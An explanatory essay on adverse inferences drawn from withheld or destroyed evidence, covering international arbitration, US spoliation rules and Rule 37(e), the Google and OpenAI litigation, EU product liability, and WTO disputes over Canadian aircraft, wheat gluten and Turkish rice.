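# Adverse Inferences from Obstruction, Refusal and Destroyed Records in Compliance Disputes

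## What an adverse inference is

An adverse inference is a factual conclusion that a judge, arbitrator or inspector draws against a party because it failed to produce or preserve evidence it controls. Such inferences are familiar from civil lawsuits and also appear in trade disputes, human rights cases and weapons inspections. They would also be relevant to agreements to limit the training of AI models, since these would depend heavily on records that the regulated party holds.

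Suppose a treaty caps the output of a type of plant and requires each member state to keep an operating log. Inspectors ask one member for the March log, and the member answers that it no longer exists. The log might have shown overproduction or nothing unusual, and it could have been lost through a disk failure, a routine clear-out or deliberate deletion. The inspectors still have to report without knowing what the log showed or why it is missing.

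### Four responses to the missing log

The inspectors might treat the missing log as evidence of what happened. A plant that stayed under its cap would usually have had little reason to lose the log, so the loss makes overproduction in March look more likely. This is an adverse inference in the strict sense. The inspectors can still weigh the missing log against shipping records or satellite pictures and decide that nothing was wrong.

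A presumption, by contrast, works by rule. The treaty might provide that a state without a log counts as having exceeded the cap unless it proves otherwise, and the inspectors would then not need to decide why the log is gone. Geneva's code of civil procedure came close to this. Under a provision quoted in *Adverse Inferences in International Arbitration* (van Houtte, 2009), if a party refused without legitimate reason to hand over a relevant document, the judge could treat the fact alleged by the other side as established.

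The party with the burden of proof must prove a disputed fact, and loses if the evidence is insufficient. The accuser normally carries this burden. If it moves to the accused state, that state loses when the evidence on March is too thin to settle the matter. Arbitrators disagree about whether a refusal moves it. Van Houtte, following the American lawyer Jeremy Sharpe, holds that only the burden of producing evidence moves. The silent party must then produce evidence or risk the inference, but the claimant still has to persuade the tribunal. The other view has support in *Adverse Inferences in International Arbitral Practice* (Greenberg and Lautenschlager, 2011), which covers 33 awards from arbitrations under the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC). One tribunal spoke of the burden shifting, while another thought this would "rarely, if ever, be appropriate". Much of this disagreement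 is about wording, because the first tribunal meant the burden on a single fact and the second meant the burden on the whole claim. In the treaty example, the accuser would still have to prove that the treaty covers the plant, even if the tribunal drew an inference about March output.

Finally, a penalty punishes the refusal itself and requires no belief about what happened in March. If the treaty obliges states to keep logs, losing one is a breach whatever the log contained. Arbitrators have a limited power of this kind. The International Bar Association's *IBA Rules on the Taking of Evidence in International Arbitration* (2020) allow a tribunal to consider a party's bad faith over evidence when it divides the costs of the case.

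Lawyers often call the inference a sanction too, as Jun (2023) does in the title *Adverse Inferences as Sanctions in International Arbitration*. Greenberg and Lautenschlager object that it is indirect evidence, to be weighed with the rest. They seem to be right when the aim is to establish what happened, because the strength of an inference should depend only on what the refusal reveals, whereas a penalty should reflect the seriousness of the fault. A clerk who carelessly throws away a log may deserve a fine, even though the mistake reveals nothing about the output. But a penalty such as a costs order does not help a party that cannot prove its case. Jun also relays Alexander Bedrosyan's argument that a party would much rather withhold a document, win and pay the costs than produce it, lose and share them.

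### How far a refusal should move opinion

The strength of an inference depends on a comparison between parties that broke the rules and parties that kept them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, puts this most simply in terms of odds:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{violation})}{P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{compliance})}$$

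The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the conduct if the party is in violation divided by its probability if the party is compliant. Suppose the inspectors initially put the chance of overproduction at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that 80% of violators and 20% of compliant states would fail to hand over the log. The ratio is then 4, so a failure to hand over the log raises the odds to 4 to 9, or a probability of about 31%.

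Counting states gives the same answer. Among 1,000 such states, 80 of the 100 violators refuse, as do 180 of the 900 compliant states. Of the 260 states that refuse, 80 are violators. Most of the states that refuse are therefore compliant, although a violator is four times as likely to refuse as a compliant state.

Now let 60% of compliant states refuse as well, because their logs would expose military or commercial secrets. The behaviour of violators has not changed at all, yet the ratio falls to 1.33 and the probability of a violation to about 13%, barely above where it started. An abstract of the article *Some Normative Inferences about Inferences in International Arbitration* makes the point without numbers: the logic is strongest when the only reasonable reading is that the evidence would have been adverse. (All of this treats the refusal rates as fixed, whereas parties that expect silence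 to count against them may behave differently.)

Whether 31% is enough depends on the standard of proof, which is how convinced the fact-finder must be to treat a fact as established. In civil cases, common-law lawyers usually ask for a balance of probabilities, or more than 50%. Lawyers from continental Europe speak of the judge's inner conviction, which van Houtte thinks comes to the same thing in practice. Starting from 10%, a refusal would need a likelihood ratio above 9 to raise the probability above 50% by itself. Allegations of fraud or corruption often attract a stricter standard. Duggal (2019), in *Principles of evidence in investor-state arbitration*, maintains that drawing an inference does not relax the burden or standard of proof, and cites a tribunal that adopted Judge Rosalyn Higgins's maxim, "the graver the charge the more confidence must there be". Breaking an arms treaty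 is among the gravest charges a state can face, so under this maxim it would require a high degree of confidence.

The result depends heavily on the other evidence. If shipping records had already brought the inspectors' estimate to 40%, the same refusal with a ratio of 4 would raise it to about 73%. With the weaker ratio of 1.33, it would reach only 47%, just short of the balance of probabilities. The shipping records must count only once. If they are the reason the inspectors asked for the March log, they are already included in the 40%, and the refusal does not make them stronger.

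### Five conditions

Nobody knows what share of compliant states would lose a log. Lawyers instead apply conditions for drawing an adverse inference, most of which indirectly test whether that share is small. The obvious sources for these conditions are the International Bar Association's rules, which parties to an arbitration may adopt by agreement, and Sharpe's 2006 article "Drawing Adverse Inferences from the Non-production of Evidence".

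Under Article 9 of the rules, a tribunal may infer that a document would be adverse to a party's interests if the party fails "without satisfactory explanation" to produce it, and either did not object in time to the other side's request or was ordered by the tribunal to produce it. A parallel paragraph covers testimony and other evidence. The text gives little guidance on when a tribunal should use this power. Greenberg and Lautenschlager found that only three of the 33 awards they studied expressly considered the rules.

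Sharpe drew a five-part test from the awards of the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which the two governments set up in 1981 to settle claims arising from the Iranian revolution and the hostage crisis. The party seeking the inference must produce all the corroborating evidence available to it, and that evidence must amount to a prima facie case. The other side must have access to the missing evidence and know, or have reason to know, that it has to produce it. The inference itself must be reasonable, consistent with the record and logically related to what the missing evidence probably contained. Jun treats all five parts as necessary, but the ICC awards follow them more loosely.

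Sharpe wrote about documents that a party withholds, and his list does not separately require that the party had a duty to keep them. Treaty disputes depend on destroyed records at least as often. Five conditions drawn from both sources are more useful for comparing such cases: a duty to keep or provide the evidence, control over it, a clear request or notice, no credible innocent explanation, and other evidence pointing the same way.

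A duty to keep records matters because organisations routinely delete them. Under the International Bar Association's rules, a party can be excused from producing a document if it is shown with reasonable likelihood to have been lost or destroyed. On its own, that rule would benefit a party that destroyed its own documents. Van Houtte therefore denies the excuse to a party responsible for the loss or destruction, and Duggal treats a failure to take reasonable care of documents as misconduct that can make an inference plausible. In the treaty example, the duty to keep the log is explicit, so it is harder to believe that the log was discarded innocently.

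On control, Livermore's *Absent Evidence* quotes a standard American jury instruction that allows an inference from an uncalled witness only where producing that witness was "peculiarly within the power" of one side. This requirement is hard to apply in practice when a party replies that the requested document does not exist. A tribunal sitting in Paris in 2004 accepted that it could draw inferences from a refusal, but declined to draw one because the requesting party could not show that the document had ever existed.

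The request has to be specific, and a complaint that the other side must be hiding something does not succeed. In the ICC awards, parties sought an inference from missing documents 19 times and obtained one 11 times. Ten of the 11 involved one or more very specific documents, and in the other the party had withheld an entire category. It is less clear whether the tribunal must have ordered production. All the successful requests in the ICC awards followed an order, but Jun describes a 2017 decision of the Paris Court of Appeal that accepted an inference without one. Van Houtte advises tribunals to warn a party that has not produced a document of the exact inference they have in mind, so that it can answer by other means.

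An innocent explanation affects the denominator of the likelihood ratio. The International Bar Association's rules recognise commercial and technical confidentiality as grounds for withholding evidence, along with "special political or institutional sensitivity", which includes material that a government has classified as secret. The tribunal must find the grounds compelling. If it does, van Houtte says, it would be wrong to presume that the party is hiding something harmful to its case. The rules also let a tribunal restrict who sees a document or, in exceptional cases, appoint an independent expert, bound to confidentiality, to read it and report only on whether the objection is sound. A party that refuses even this has a much weaker excuse, because its secret would have been reasonably safe.

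Other evidence raises the starting probability and also determines what the inference can be about. Greenberg and Lautenschlager give an example modelled on a real award. A buyer took ten shipments of raw material, mixed the first six with other stock and sold them on, and began testing only after customers complained. Tests showed that the last four shipments were far below the contract standard, and there were signs that the seller had conspired with a laboratory to forge its quality reports. When the seller refused the tribunal's order to produce the documents behind those reports, the tribunal inferred that all ten shipments were defective, even though there were no tests of the first six.

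That case also shows confusion over the term "prima facie". Strictly, it means enough evidence to win if the other side does not answer, and a party with that much evidence hardly needs an inference. The buyer did need one, because without it the claim for the first six shipments would have failed even if the seller had not answered. Greenberg and Lautenschlager therefore use the term for weaker evidence that only makes the claim plausible. Van Houtte is warier of cases with so little evidence, but they all agree that nobody can win on an inference alone.

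The inference must also stay within what the missing document could have shown. In a case before the Iran–United States tribunal, a woman who said she owned certain bearer shares asked for an inference from Iran's failure to produce the company's share register. The arbitrators refused because Iranian law did not require companies to record transfers of bearer shares in the register, so it might well not have shown whether she owned them. Van Houtte adds that an inference can support general conclusions but not details. A missing March log may support the conclusion that the plant exceeded its cap, but it cannot show by how much.

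Express inferences are uncommon because there are so many hurdles. The ICC awards contained 36 requests for one. Tribunals drew 12, seven of which decided the outcome, and in 20 instances they said they could reach their conclusion without one. These figures probably understate the effect of refusals because, as van Houtte suspects, a party's obstruction often influences arbitrators who don't mention it in their reasons.

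### Why disputes between states are harder

A domestic court can issue a subpoena, fine or jail a person who ignores it, and have police search an office. Arbitrators have none of these powers, though a national court will occasionally use its own to help them. States in a dispute usually have no such court to turn to. Dunworth (2019), in *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties*, notes that the international system has no supreme body with authority to impose sanctions for non-compliance, so each treaty needs its own machinery. The Hague Convention of 1899, an early attempt to organise arbitration between states, let a tribunal demand documents and explanations from the parties. If a state refused, Jun records, the tribunal was to take note of it, but the convention provided for no further consequence.

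An adverse inference is more valuable when a tribunal cannot compel evidence, since it may be the only consequence available. But the need for states' consent is a reason for caution. International tribunals have jurisdiction only because states agreed to it, and Duggal argues that states are unlikely to join a system in which aggressive inferences produce many false findings of liability.

State secrets make a refusal weaker evidence of a breach. A company that withholds a quality report has few honest reasons to do so, but a compliant state may refuse to open a military site because of what else is there, and may refuse every foreign inspector as a matter of settled policy. Such states resemble the 60% in the second calculation, so we can infer little from their refusals about whether they broke the treaty. A domestic judge who doubted a claim of secrecy could order the papers produced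 and read them in private. The other members of a treaty can check such an excuse only if the state agreed beforehand to some form of protected access and still honours the agreement when the inspectors arrive.

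## Destroyed records in domestic courts

In *Armory v Delamirie*, a King's Bench case of July 1722, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop to learn what it was. The apprentice pretended to weigh it, removed the stones and told his master that it came to three halfpence. The boy refused that sum and asked for the jewel back, but got only the empty setting. He sued the goldsmith for the jewel's value. The judge told the jurors that unless the goldsmith produced the jewel and showed that it was not of the finest quality, they should "presume the strongest against him" and award the value of the best jewels. Lawyers know the principle by the Latin maxim *omnia praesumuntur contra spoliatorem*, meaning that all things are presumed against the person who destroys evidence.

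The presumption concerned only the stones' value, since the boy had already shown that the shop took them. The goldsmith could have avoided the direction by producing them, but his failure to do so does not by itself justify such a high figure. A goldsmith who had kept a middling stone would also have wanted to hide it, so the failure suggests only that the stone was worth more than three halfpence. Deterrence better explains the rest of the award, because if the jury had assumed an average stone, anyone who took a fine one would have gained by hiding it.

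Courts still draw adverse inferences for both an evidential reason, that people seldom destroy records that would help them, and a deterrent one, that nobody should profit from destroying evidence. The two reasons conflict when a party loses records through carelessness, as when a clerk throws away a log, and when a party deliberately deletes a file but a surviving copy turns out to be harmless. Jurors may not distinguish between the two reasons. *Spoliation of Evidence* (2005), a law review article on New York practice, warns that a jury may find against a party merely because it altered evidence, and quotes a federal court's remark that an adverse inference instruction "often ends litigation".

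### Whether carelessness is enough

In 2002 the federal appeals court in New York decided that carelessness could be enough to justify an adverse inference. *Residential Funding Corporation v. DeGeorge Financial Corp* was a contract dispute about events in late 1998. DeGeorge asked for Residential Funding's emails, which were on backup tapes. Residential Funding hired a contractor to retrieve them and eventually produced emails from earlier in the year, but none from October to December. It handed over the tapes three days before the trial was to begin. Within four days, DeGeorge's own contractor found 950,000 emails from November and December. There was time to print only 4,000, of which 30 were relevant, and none of these appeared to damage Residential Funding.

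DeGeorge asked the trial judge to tell the jury to presume that the missing emails would have disproved Residential Funding's case. The judge refused because she found neither bad faith nor gross negligence, and the jury awarded Residential Funding $96.4 million. The appeals court held that she had applied the wrong standard. It said ordinary negligence could justify the instruction because "each party should bear the risk of its own negligence", and it adopted an earlier judge's view that the loss hurts the other side equally whether it was wilful or careless. Under this third rationale, a court gives the instruction to decide who should suffer from the uncertainty, not because the loss is revealing or mainly to punish.

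The court did not order an inference. DeGeorge still needed some evidence that the missing emails were of the kind it alleged, although bad faith or gross negligence by the other side could often serve as that evidence. It sent the case back so that DeGeorge could examine the tapes and renew its request, but allowed a new trial only if the failure had harmed DeGeorge's case.

The 30 emails show the problem with presuming that carelessly lost records were harmful. With the instruction, the jurors would have presumed that the missing emails disproved Residential Funding's case, although the very few that the parties had managed to read did it no apparent harm. The unread ones could have been worse. A careless party will usually lose helpful files about as often as harmful ones, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The main exception is a party that neglects its records because it suspects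 they contain something harmful, which is already close to intent.

### Rule 37(e) step by step

Until 2015, federal courts disagreed about whether negligence could justify an adverse inference. According to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the journal *Judicature*, four regional appeals courts had accepted that it could, and a fifth had done so in at least one circumstance. An amendment to Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure settled the question for electronic information from 1 December 2015, but it did not change the law on paper documents or physical objects.

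The rule applies only if the party should have preserved the information for the lawsuit. That duty begins when a party can reasonably foresee litigation, possibly long before anyone files a claim. According to the drafting committee's note, reprinted in e-Discovery Team's *Rule 37(e)*, a duty to keep records that comes from another source does not automatically count. A company that breaks a record-keeping regulation, such as one on AI systems, has therefore not necessarily breached a duty to its opponent in court.

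Next, the party must have lost the information because it did not take reasonable steps to keep it. The committee does not expect perfection, so the rule does not apply if a flood, a failed cloud service or a malicious program destroys data despite sensible precautions. Judges should also consider what preservation would have cost, and expect less of an individual than of a company with long experience of litigation.

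The judge must then decide whether the lost information can be replaced. Electronic information often exists in several places, so a message missing from one account may survive in another. If the other side can obtain the same information elsewhere, the court takes no further measures.

If the lost data cannot be replaced, the judge considers whether the loss harmed the other side's case. The rule does not say who must prove this, because it can be unfair to ask a party to show the importance of a file it has never seen. A judge who finds harm may order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure it. The judge might exclude evidence that the lost data could have contradicted, or let both sides tell the jury about the loss. The jurors may then weigh the loss with the other evidence, but the judge may not instruct them that they can infer the data were unfavourable.

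The court can give that instruction only if it finds that the party acted with "intent to deprive another party of the information's use in the litigation". A judge who makes this finding may presume that the information was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must do so, or end the case by dismissing it or entering a default judgment. The restriction also applies to judges sitting without a jury. The other side does not have to prove prejudice separately, since the intent suggests that the information would have helped its case. Even so, the committee advises judges not to use these measures if the lost information was relatively unimportant.

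The committee rejected *Residential Funding* by name on the evidential ground that negligence "does not logically support that inference". An inference after a negligent loss could tip a trial in a way that the lost information never would have. This seems right as a matter of probability, but the severe measures are not purely evidential, because a default judgment decides the case whatever the evidence would have shown. The rule therefore still allows punishment, but only when a party meant to keep evidence from its opponent. An earlier, looser draft, as quoted by Allman (2024), would have allowed an adverse inference instruction for "willful" conduct that caused substantial prejudice. That might have covered a company that wiped an old server on purpose to save money.

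Courts have applied the amended federal rule less uniformly than its drafters wanted. *Amended Rule 37(e)*, a later article in *Judicature*, counted about 100 district court opinions that referred to or applied the rule and more than 60 decisions that ignored it, often without explanation. State courts follow their own law. New York's highest court held on 15 December 2015, two weeks after the federal amendment took effect, that negligent destruction could still support an adverse inference (*Adverse Inference Charge Appropriate Even Where Evidence Negligently Destroyed*, Commercial Division Blog, 2015). A company that carelessly loses its emails may therefore face an inference in a New York state court that a federal court in the same city would refuse to draw.

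The timing of a deletion can help prove intent. In September 2026 Judge Susan Illston ruled on Signal messages that Karen Evans, a former acting head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, had deleted. Burris (2026) quotes the order in *Trump officials caught 'intentionally destroying' evidence during court battle*. Evans shortened the automatic deletion timer on one of the agency's chats after the plaintiffs had named her as a defendant and while their emergency motion was pending. She had previously been in charge of her department's record-preservation policies, which made an innocent mistake hard to believe. Illston found an intent to deprive and held that the plaintiffs were entitled to a presumption that the lost information was unfavourable to the defendants.

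### Google's deleted chats

Intent is harder to judge when a company set up the deletion long before the lawsuit. According to a Justice Department court filing, Google's internal chat program kept messages for only 24 hours if the "history" setting was off, which was the default for every one-to-one chat. The practice dates from 2008. *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful*, by Edelman, a critic of the company who has collected the filings from several cases, quotes a memo from that year that announced the change and asked employees to "think twice" before writing about "hot topics". Later training material described such chats as better than email because Google did not retain them.

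Google kept deleting chats after litigation became foreseeable, and it let employees who were under orders to preserve evidence decide which ones to save. Many organisations delete routine messages, so the policy would have revealed little if Google had suspended it in time. In a lawsuit brought by Texas and other states, the plaintiffs' expert calculated that at least 18,566 of 21,269 messages in a sample log, or 87%, were gone. According to Edelman's summary, none of the employees in that log had personally turned the history on for any conversation during the period it covered.

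These facts came first before a jury, in a suit that Epic Games, the maker of the video game Fortnite, filed against Google in 2020 over its control of the Play Store, where most Android users get their apps. Judge James Donato held a hearing on the chats in January 2023 and found that Google had "wilfully" failed to keep relevant evidence, as Daily Maverick (2024) reported. He then chose a permissive instruction, which left the inference to the jurors. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Final Jury Instructions for Epic Trial* (2023) told them that they had seen evidence that chats "were deleted with the intent to prevent their use in litigation", and that they "may infer" that the messages would have been unfavourable to Google.

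The jury found unanimously for Epic on 11 December 2023, after a trial with 45 witnesses. Nobody can tell how much the inference contributed to the verdict, because the other evidence was strong. The appeals court's opinion in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC* (McKeown, 2025) describes Google's deals with 22 leading game developers, who received money and other benefits for not launching on rival Android app stores. Users who tried to download an app from a website sometimes had to click through as many as 14 warning screens.

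The appeals court upheld the verdict in July 2025, and Google (2025) petitioned the Supreme Court in October. The appeal did not challenge the jury instruction. Google had told the appeals court that the chats were "not relevant to any legal argument" it was making, according to the *Amicus Brief* of the American Economic Liberties Project, a group that campaigns against monopolies. The brief also noted Donato's view that the record would have justified stronger sanctions.

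Judge Amit Mehta considered the same practice in the federal government's case over internet search, which he tried without a jury. The Justice Department asked for an adverse inference under Rule 37(e). In August 2024 Mehta ruled that Google had illegally monopolised search but declined to sanction it, as Reuters' *In landmark Google ruling, a warning to companies about preserving evidence* (2024) reported. According to PYMNTS, his discussion of sanctions took up three pages at the end of a 286-page opinion. He still criticised Google, writing that it had trained its employees "rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence" and that a company that leaves preservation to its staff does so "at its own peril".

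In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema reached a similar result in the government's case over online advertising. She found that Google had monopolised two advertising markets and said its disregard of the rules on preserving evidence "may well be sanctionable", but she imposed no sanction "at this juncture", according to IPWatchdog's *In Latest Antitrust Blow for Google, Judge Finds Search Giant Monopolizes Certain* (2025).

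The judges' different roles explain much of the contrast. Donato had to decide what to tell the jurors before they reached a verdict, while Mehta and Brinkema could examine the surviving evidence before asking whether an inference would change anything. Private plaintiffs in New York later argued that Mehta and Brinkema had withheld an inference only because they had already found Google liable and did not need it. The plaintiffs had an interest in saying so, but their explanation is plausible. Arbitrators did the same in 20 of the 36 requests that Greenberg and Lautenschlager studied.

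An adverse inference does not resolve every issue. Brinkema rejected a claim about a third advertising market and did not use the missing chats to support it. Perhaps the chats could not have helped much, because candid messages between employees are good evidence of a company's intent but weaker evidence of where one market ends and another begins.

Koenig's *Foes Urge Court To Assume Google Hid Evidence* (June 2025) reported that the New York plaintiffs also wanted the court to presume that the deleted chats hid key evidence of monopolisation. In October 2025, Judge Kevin Castel made Brinkema's findings binding on Google in their cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Ad Cases Show How Binding Government Judgments Shape MDLs* (2026). The plaintiffs could then rely on findings that Brinkema had made without drawing any inference from the chats.

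Edelman complains that Google has faced no real penalty for years of deletion. On the evidential view, this is not a failure, because the two judges who refused sanctions still found Google liable. But the lack of a penalty weakens deterrence, since a company that expects to lose anyway risks little by deleting its chats, and one with a closer case may win because of what it deleted.

### OpenAI's datasets and chat logs

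In copyright lawsuits against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, authors accuse the company of training its models on pirated books. They want to know why it deleted two datasets, Books1 and Books2, in 2022, the year before they sued. To obtain an adverse inference under Rule 37(e), they would have to show that OpenAI could foresee litigation when it deleted the data and that it meant to keep the data from an opponent. OpenAI first said it deleted the datasets because it had stopped using them, and later claimed that its reasons were protected by legal privilege. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to hand over internal communications about the deletion. The order gave the plaintiffs access to evidence of intent but did not decide whether the court should draw an adverse inference.

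Wang had also tried to prevent records from being lost. In May 2025, at the request of news publishers including *The New York Times*, she ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, even where users had asked for deletion. The publishers wanted to search the logs for copies of their articles. OpenAI objected that the order would damage its users' privacy, and its obligation to keep new logs ended that September. The dispute then moved to a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and in January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order to produce it. Preserving evidence avoids the need to guess at its contents, but here much of the burden fell on users who had no part in the lawsuit.

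### Presumed defects in European law

The European Union has adopted a presumption that does not depend on intent. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, and expressly covers software, including AI systems. The 1985 directive still governs products marketed before the new rules take effect. An injured person must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, which is difficult when the manufacturer holds the technical records.

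Article 9 therefore lets a court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, once the claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees a document. If the defendant does not disclose the evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective, though the defendant can rebut this presumption. The claimant must still prove the damage and establish causation, although other presumptions in the article can help with causation.

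The directive's rule differs from Rule 37(e) in its trigger as well as its strength. Under the American rule, the information no longer exists, and the court considers why the party lost it. The directive applies when a defendant fails to produce evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, so there is less need to examine the defendant's state of mind. Trade secrecy is also a weaker excuse for withholding the material because the court can keep it confidential, as in arbitration.

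In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for fault-based claims. It would have let courts order the disclosure or preservation of evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a defendant disobeyed, the court would have presumed the breach of the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove, unless the defendant rebutted the presumption. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

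The withdrawn text dealt more directly with destroyed records, because its presumption also applied to a defendant that disobeyed an order to preserve evidence. Article 9 of the product directive covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a manufacturer that deleted its logs before the claim could argue that it had nothing to disclose. The claimant would then have to rely on national law on destroyed evidence, or on a separate provision of Article 10 that eases the burden of proof in technically complex cases.

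## Refusing information to a World Trade Organization panel

A government that thinks another has broken trade rules can take the dispute to the World Trade Organization (WTO), where a panel, usually of three people, hears the case. Like arbitrators, the panel can ask for documents but cannot compel anyone to produce them. Under Article 13.1 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding, the WTO's procedural agreement (reprinted in the WTO's Analytical Index), panels have "the right to seek information" from any person or organisation they think appropriate, and a member government "should respond promptly and fully". The article provides no consequence for a member that does not, but the Appellate Body, which heard appeals from panels until it ran out of members in 2020, supplied one in 1999.

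### Canada's aircraft loans

Brazil had complained that Canada was subsidising exports of regional aircraft. Part of the complaint concerned the Export Development Corporation, a Canadian state lender that financed purchases by foreign airlines. A loan is a subsidy under WTO rules only if it gives the recipient a "benefit", which the panel took to mean better terms than the market would offer. Brazil wanted the terms of one deal, with the American airline group ASA Holdings. Canada refused to give them to Brazil during consultations before the case, and later refused to give them to the panel.

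In *Canada – Measures Affecting the Export of Civilian Aircraft* (1999), the WTO's Appellate Body read the word "should" in Article 13.1 as creating a legal duty to answer a panel's requests for information. It reasoned that otherwise a party to a dispute could prevent the panel from finding the facts. Canada argued that it did not have to answer until Brazil had established a prima facie case. The Appellate Body replied that a panel may need the information to decide whether there is a prima facie case, and that this decision does not belong to a party. Canada also complained that the panel's procedures for protecting business secrets were too weak. But Canada had proposed those procedures, the panel had changed them in only one respect, and Canada then asked the Appellate Body to use the same ones on appeal.

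The Appellate Body confirmed that panels may draw adverse inferences from a party's refusal to provide information, even before the other side has a prima facie case. It regarded such an inference as a conclusion that a panel might reasonably reach from the facts, not as a "punishment" or "penalty". It also wanted panels to remind parties during a case that a refusal may lead to an inference. Van Houtte gives arbitrators similar advice.

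Brazil still lost on the ASA loan. Its evidence was ASA's financial filings, figures on the lender's profit margins and a remark by the lender's former president that its financing gave Canadian exporters an "edge". The panel had found insufficient basis for an adverse inference because Brazil had made "no attempt to demonstrate" that ASA borrowed on below-market terms. The Appellate Body found this reasoning less than clear and wrote that it "might well have concluded" that the withheld information was damaging to Canada. But it could overturn the panel only for an error of law or an abuse of discretion, and it found neither. The claim remained "not proven", although Brazil could bring a new complaint.

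Brazil may have had the missing evidence all along. On appeal, it pointed out that the ASA financing ran for 16.5 years, while an arrangement among members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) allowed ten at most. Brazil had told the panel about both the length of the financing and the OECD arrangement, but in different contexts and without connecting them. The Appellate Body refused to consider the argument because doing so would have required examining new facts. The long repayment period would have given the panel a specific reason to suspect that the hidden terms were generous, although it would not have proved that the loan was cheap.

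The evidence made a fairly good case for an adverse inference. A state lender has honest reasons to protect its customers' terms, so a refusal alone would reveal little. But Canada could have disclosed the terms under secrecy rules it had largely written, and proof of a market rate would have defeated the claim. It is hard to see why a lender with an ordinary commercial loan would still withhold the terms, unless it feared setting a precedent for its other customers.

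### An important fact among others

The United States soon refused a panel's request for information in similar circumstances. It had restricted imports of wheat gluten, a protein used in baking, after its International Trade Commission found the imports were harming American producers. The European Communities challenged the restriction, and the panel asked for business figures that the commission had removed from its published report. The panel offered two procedures for protecting the figures, but the United States rejected both and offered to show the figures to the panel alone. The panel declined because that would have meant communicating with one side about evidence the other could not see.

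In *US – Wheat Gluten* (2000), the WTO's Appellate Body deplored the American conduct but rejected the European argument that the panel should have drawn adverse inferences. It held that a refusal to provide information is "an important fact", but that a panel must weigh it with the other relevant facts to assess the case objectively. A party that appeals a panel's failure to draw an inference must identify the facts that support the inference, say what the panel should have inferred and explain why the failure was an error of law. The Europeans had specified little more than that the inferences should favour them.

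Under the two appeal rulings, a panel that declines to draw an inference will rarely commit an error of law, even if the appeal judges would have drawn one. This discretion favours the party that refused, since the other side usually cannot find out what the withheld information contained.

The Europeans nevertheless won one disputed point without an adverse inference. The American commission had a duty to publish a report explaining its conclusions. Producers made gluten alongside starch and other products, so the apparent losses on gluten depended on how they divided their costs among the products. The commission wrote only that it had carefully reviewed the producers' methods and found them appropriate. The panel accepted this after the United States explained further during the case, but the Appellate Body reversed the panel's finding because the published report had to be adequate by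 itself. When a party has a duty to give reasons, a tribunal can find those reasons inadequate without inferring what the withheld figures contain.

### Turkey's rice certificates

Panels had rarely drawn an adverse inference before 2007, when one decided a dispute over Turkish rice imports. Every rice importer needed a certificate of control from Turkey's agriculture ministry, officially to show that the rice met health and safety standards. Importers who bought Turkish rice could bring in limited amounts of foreign rice at reduced tariffs. The United States alleged that since September 2003 the ministry had repeatedly stopped issuing certificates for rice outside these quotas, even though importers were willing to pay the full duty.

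Turkey answered that it approved certificates regularly. According to the WTO panel's report, *Turkey – Measures Affecting the Importation of Rice* (2007), Turkey first put the total at 2,223 between 2003 and September 2006, then updated it to 2,242. The panel asked for copies of the 2,223. Turkey replied that copies were available but that its ministries were not authorised to hand them all over. The panel then asked for at least 56 approved certificates that the United States considered relevant because they related to the period of the alleged violation. It also asked how many certificates the ministry had approved after first rejecting the application, and suggested that Turkey black out the companies' names.

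Turkey cited its statistics law, under which officials could face criminal penalties for releasing confidential data as evidence. It feared leaks because the United States was in regular contact with Turkish rice traders. It also said the ministry's records did not show which certificates had followed an earlier rejection. Finally, it offered the 56 certificates with the names removed, on condition that only the panel and WTO staff saw them. The panel refused this condition, as the wheat gluten panel had, and noted that Turkey had never asked for special confidentiality procedures.

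This last offer undermined Turkey's excuse. If Turkish law allowed the certificates to be released once the names were removed, Turkey had little reason to keep them from the United States. If it did not, Turkey could not lawfully have shown them to the panel either. The offer was also weak evidence that Turkey had nothing to hide. A party with damaging documents would not normally show them to its judges, but the wheat gluten panel had already turned down such an offer, so there was little risk that this panel would accept.

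The United States had other evidence. In documents known as letters of acceptance, ministry officials had repeatedly recommended that the minister suspend certificates for rice imported outside the quotas. Some importers had challenged refusals in Turkish courts and lost. In a pleading to the panel, the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) pointed out that at least two of those courts had treated the letters as binding, at the Turkish government's urging. Turkey now told the panel that the letters had no legal force. A Turkish minister had also written to the United States promising certificates from 1 April 2006, which suggested that the ministry had been withholding them until then.

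The panel decided that these documents made a prima facie case. It then found no evidence to support Turkey's defence and drew inferences from the refusal. According to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Importation of Rice*, the panel concluded that Turkey's decision to "deny, or fail to grant" certificates for certain periods was an unlawful restriction on imports.

The panel's draft called these inferences "adverse". The final report calls them "appropriate", at the request of the United States, but the inferences themselves did not change. The United States argued that "adverse inferences" appears only in an annex to the WTO's subsidies agreement, which did not apply to rice certificates. This was not very convincing, because the Appellate Body had already used the phrase more widely. Although the United States won the case, it may have wanted milder language because it is often a defendant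 at the WTO and had itself refused information in the wheat gluten case.

It is less clear whether the inference helped to build the American case or only to defeat the Turkish defence. In stating the general rules, the panel said it would consider a refusal at both stages, but when it applied them, it found a prima facie case from the documents and used the refusal only against Turkey's reply. Since Turkey had no effective answer to that case, the panel could probably have reached the same result without the inference. The refusal may still have made the panel more willing to accept the American evidence, which included only a few rejection letters.

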